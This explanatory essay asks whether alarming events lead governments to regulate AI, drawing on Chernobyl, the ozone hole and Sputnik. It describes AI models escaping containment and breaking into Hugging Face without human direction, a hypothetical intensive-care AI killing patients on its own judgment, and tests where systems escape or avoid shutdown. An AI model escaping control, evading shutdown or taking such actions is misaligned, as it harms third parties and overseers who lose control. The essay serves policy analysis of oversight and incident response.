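The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant led to quick international action after calmer talks over the previous two decades had failed. In the 1960s, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave up on a draft treaty on mutual help in nuclear emergencies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a new treaty. Governments expected the negotiations to take too long and settled for voluntary guidelines, which the agency issued in 1984 and 1985. This history comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International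 Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

| Date in 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 April | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine |
| 28 April | Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detect the fallout, and the Soviet Union admits the accident |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board decides to have experts draft two treaties |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 countries write them |
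| 26 September | The IAEA's members adopt both treaties, and 50 countries sign at once |
| 27 October | The treaty on early notification takes effect |

The drafting took 26 days, according to the dates in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The experts had the guidelines to start from.

One treaty covered emergency assistance and the other early notification. The notification treaty requires a country to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country. Under the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), governments "may" report other accidents but do not have to, and they can opt out of the binding procedures for settling disputes. The treaty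 needed the consent of only three countries to take effect.

Some governments wanted the treaty to go further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The Netherlands proposed that countries report every accident that required emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred this and other proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The treaty did not cover nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-armed states promised to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

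The treaty might not have made the Soviet Union give warning sooner. The head of the Soviet delegation said officials had delayed because they did not grasp the scale of the accident or realise that fallout would cross the border. The treaty's duty to report depends on officials making those same judgements. The Soviet Union had also helped to write the earlier guidelines. Asked what difference the treaty would have made, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, said only that an obligation was different from a guideline.

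Both treaties dealt with what governments should do after an accident. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and one on radioactive waste in 1997. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation.

Alarm thus led governments to turn reporting guidelines into legal duties within five months, but an agreement on preventing accidents took eight years. Agreeing on reporting before prevention could be disastrous with AI, because a duty to report loss of control would be of little use once nobody could reverse it.

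### Five conditions for an agreement

A comparison of Chernobyl with three other cases suggests five conditions that make international agreement after a shock more likely.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
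| Governments' interests are aligned | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A solution is ready | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | Weak treaty after more than three years of talks |

In 1974, scientists proposed that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for the next ten years. When scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, so it stopped opposing a treaty.

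Both clear successes met all five conditions, so the four cases cannot show which mattered most. It is also hard to judge in advance whether interests are aligned. Ronald Reagan's administration generally opposed regulation, so few people would have expected it to champion the ozone treaty, as it did.

A severe disaster may also produce no new treaty because relevant treaties already exist. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments mainly stressed carrying out existing agreements, according to the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes*.

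AI meets few of these conditions. No international body has both the technical knowledge and the authority that the IAEA had in 1986. After an accident, people could argue over whether to blame the model, the company that used it or someone who misused it. The harm could easily cross borders, but the United States and China might disagree about what to do.

A warning that leads to no treaty can still prepare people for the next warning. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an organisation to inspect its members' plants. Plant operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl.

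### After the point of no return

If people recognised AI loss of control as late as depositors run on a long-insolvent bank, governments could no longer prevent a catastrophe, however well they worked together.

Suppose the point of no return is five years away, although nobody knows this. If it takes 18 months to negotiate an effective agreement and put it into force, governments must recognise the danger within 42 months. If they have already drafted the agreement and need only five months, they can recognise the danger as late as month 55. If recognition is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, having the draft ready raises the chance of acting in time from 35 to 46 per cent.

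The most convincing events may happen only when it is too late to respond. One AI researcher, asked what evidence would change their mind, said it would be an AI taking control of a data centre.

In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, people sceptical about AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They would raise this to 1 per cent if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they would raise it only to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. They may have expected people to respond strongly to such incidents, which would make a later catastrophe less likely.

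On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that gives people a second chance. A useful warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might then conclude that only weak or badly run systems were dangerous.

### Would people recognise the warning?

The essay on warning shots discussed earlier, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, lists eight conditions. The event must be likely to happen, timely, sudden, unexpected, visceral (meaning that it makes a strong impression), visibly linked to AI and followed by a backlash. A suitable response must also be available. The essay does not grade this last condition, because it depends more on preparation than on the event.

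| Event | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that AI helped to cause | Frightening, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI, and AI could help fight it |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual, and armed forces like the results |
| Armed robots | Frightening to watch | Gradual, and robots can spare soldiers' lives |
| Much better drone software | Could be a sudden leap | Governments may want more of it |
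| Cyberattack on essential services | Disrupts daily life, and AI's role may be easy to detect | People expect such attacks, and defenders want AI too |

A pandemic would make the strongest impression, but scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 and the 1918 flu began. Proving that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus could be harder still, particularly if the company had not kept the conversation. A severe pandemic might also leave governments too busy to regulate AI, while AI development continued.

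The American military began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to help find targets, in 2017, and it now has an estimated 80,000 users. It spread without any single moment of public alarm. Ukraine's general staff says robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 per cent, so people who see armed robots may want their own army to have them.

Every row of the table is weak on backlash, because AI can look like the best remedy for the harm it has done. The framework paper concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. But it leaves systems that escape human control for later work, although these are the closest match to AI loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would do well on several of the framework's conditions, because it was sudden, it happened while people could still respond, and OpenAI admitted its models were responsible. But it injured nobody,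 which made it less frightening.

It is also hard for any one event to meet all eight conditions. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all eight would be only 17 per cent. But if ten such events occurred, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one met them all. The real chance would be lower if people became used to such events.

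A campaigner for a pause in AI development has criticised the hope that a disaster will win the argument for people worried about AI. An AI system running intensive care machines might, for example, kill patients because it decided that they would suffer less, and cost less, if they died. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest, so the next such event would alarm them less.

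In this view, an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea what it would mean. The campaigner had thought for years about what it would imply if a machine could hold a conversation, and left a career in another field after using ChatGPT. Someone who had never considered the question might have been impressed only briefly.

This is a good argument for explaining the danger in advance, but it does not show that shocks are useless. Even if the public ignores an accident, engineers may learn how to prevent the next one, as investigators do after a plane crash. Explanations may also fail to reach everyone. *Warning shots*, an essay on whether society can still respond to such events, argues that political groups now see such different information that they live in different realities. An event could therefore convince one group but not another.

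### When nothing bad happened

A near miss can reassure people, just as surviving a run can make a bank look stronger. Some people think the nuclear near misses of the Cold War show how close the world came to disaster, while others think they show that the safeguards worked.

Both reactions can be partly right. Suppose someone expects an AI system to escape from a test about once every ten years. She thinks the chance that each escape causes a disaster is either 1 per cent or 20 per cent, and considers the two equally likely, so she expects about one disaster a century. Then five systems escape in one year, and none causes harm.

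The harmless outcomes make the lower figure more likely, so her estimate of the danger from each escape falls from 10.5 to 5.9 per cent. But if escapes continue at five a year, the chance of a disaster in the next year is about 21 per cent. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would feel safer, even though the overall danger had risen about twentyfold.

Governments can agree in advance to take near misses seriously. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how other industries do this. International aviation rules require blame-free investigations of near misses, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. European rules for financial firms also combine computer failures that share a cause, so several small incidents can count as one large one. AI has no settled practice of this kind, and official definitions differ on whether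 an incident must cause actual harm.

A company or government could also say beforehand which test result would make it change course. It would then find that result harder to explain away, although it could still break its promise.

### Alarm about a rival

The Soviet Union alarmed Americans in October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded by spending more on science and missiles and creating a space agency. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit followed only in 1967.

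Sputnik made Americans worry about falling behind the Soviet Union. An AI incident could have the same effect if governments concluded that the technology was powerful and that a rival might master it first. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build systems to defend against the next attack.

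A frightened government might also sabotage a rival's AI project. Suppose two states each gain 4 units if neither attacks. A state that attacks first gains 3, and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Neither wants to attack a state it trusts to hold back. But a state that puts the chance of an attack above 50 per cent does better to attack too.

A public shock that raised this estimate from 30 to 60 per cent could therefore make both states attack, even though both would prefer peace. They would be like depositors who run on a sound bank because they expect each other to run. Private talks between governments could help, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend setting up channels for them before a crisis. With these numbers, a state gains nothing by being attacked or by attacking a state that would hold back, so a credible promise of restraint could keep the peace.

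If both governments instead believed that neither could control the system it was building, each would have a reason to stop, because sabotaging its rival would still leave it exposed to its own project.

### The right lesson from the Hugging Face breach

Even when an event leads to action, people may choose the wrong remedy. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, alarm about machines too powerful to control was steering Congress towards kill switches. But she writes that ordinary failures at the company had caused the breach.

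OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain the models. No outside body was supervising the test, and it was unclear who would be liable for harm to another company. In Klonick's view, OpenAI's announcement also worked as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of control as proof of how capable the models were. She does not suggest that the company staged the breach.

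She prefers what she calls an unglamorous agenda of mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal tests. A hasty choice could be hard to undo. Her example is the law behind website cookie notices, which is still in force even though people know it does little good.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by contrast, Christopher Covino, Matthew Mittelsteadt and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, call the breach a "clear warning shot" about the growing abilities of AI systems and developers' difficulty in controlling them. They describe it as the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems without human direction. They expect more serious incidents if safety research does not keep up.

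| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models begin to escape through a software flaw that nobody knew about |
| 11–13 July | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes it public |

This timeline supports Klonick's doubts about kill switches. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until at least five days after the attack ended, and nobody can switch off a system in time without knowing it has escaped. But she contrasts the AI Kill Switch Act too sharply with the measures she wants, since the Act would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is one of those measures.

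It also complicates her claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw it did not know about, although better monitoring might have caught the escape sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly supports her. It reports that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives were not enough to prevent the incidents.

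The two sides agree on much of what to do. Covino and colleagues also want common standards for reporting incidents and more oversight of models that companies use internally. They warn that state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report this breach. Their plan goes further on research into keeping AI systems under control and on giving defenders access to powerful models. Hugging Face had complained that safeguards on commercial models hindered its response.

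The disagreement matters most for future systems. If a careful company could contain any model it built, Klonick's measures might be enough. If more capable models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, good security will delay an escape but may not prevent one. The July breach does not show which is true, because OpenAI had both a powerful model and weak containment.

Congress has not locked itself into the wrong remedy so far, because it had passed none of its main AI proposals by December.

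### When each side is right

Sudden alarm is most likely to help if governments still have time to act and if they fear that their own AI systems, as well as a rival's, could escape control. They also need a plan that addresses the right danger, and a body they trust to convene them and check that they keep their promises. In 1986, governments met enough of these conditions to agree on reporting nuclear accidents, but not on preventing them.

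Alarm is more likely to do harm if each government sees the danger mainly in its rival's systems, or would gain an advantage by moving first. It may also do harm if the only available plan was written for a different problem. When an incident has caused no damage and nobody has agreed in advance to investigate it, people may simply become more confident.

The risk of acting too late and the risk of acting too hastily call for opposite responses. Nobody knows whether the point of no return is closer to two years away or thirty. If it is two years away, a crude limit on AI development now may be better than a well-designed one in three years. If it is thirty years away, governments can wait for better evidence and avoid rules that are hard to remove.

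A temporary measure could reduce both risks. For example, governments might agree to pause the most dangerous work for six months and let the pause expire unless they renewed it. Like the bank holiday of 1933, this would give officials time. But for an AI pause to work, governments would have to stay interested long enough to use that time, and be able to tell which systems were safe when it ended.
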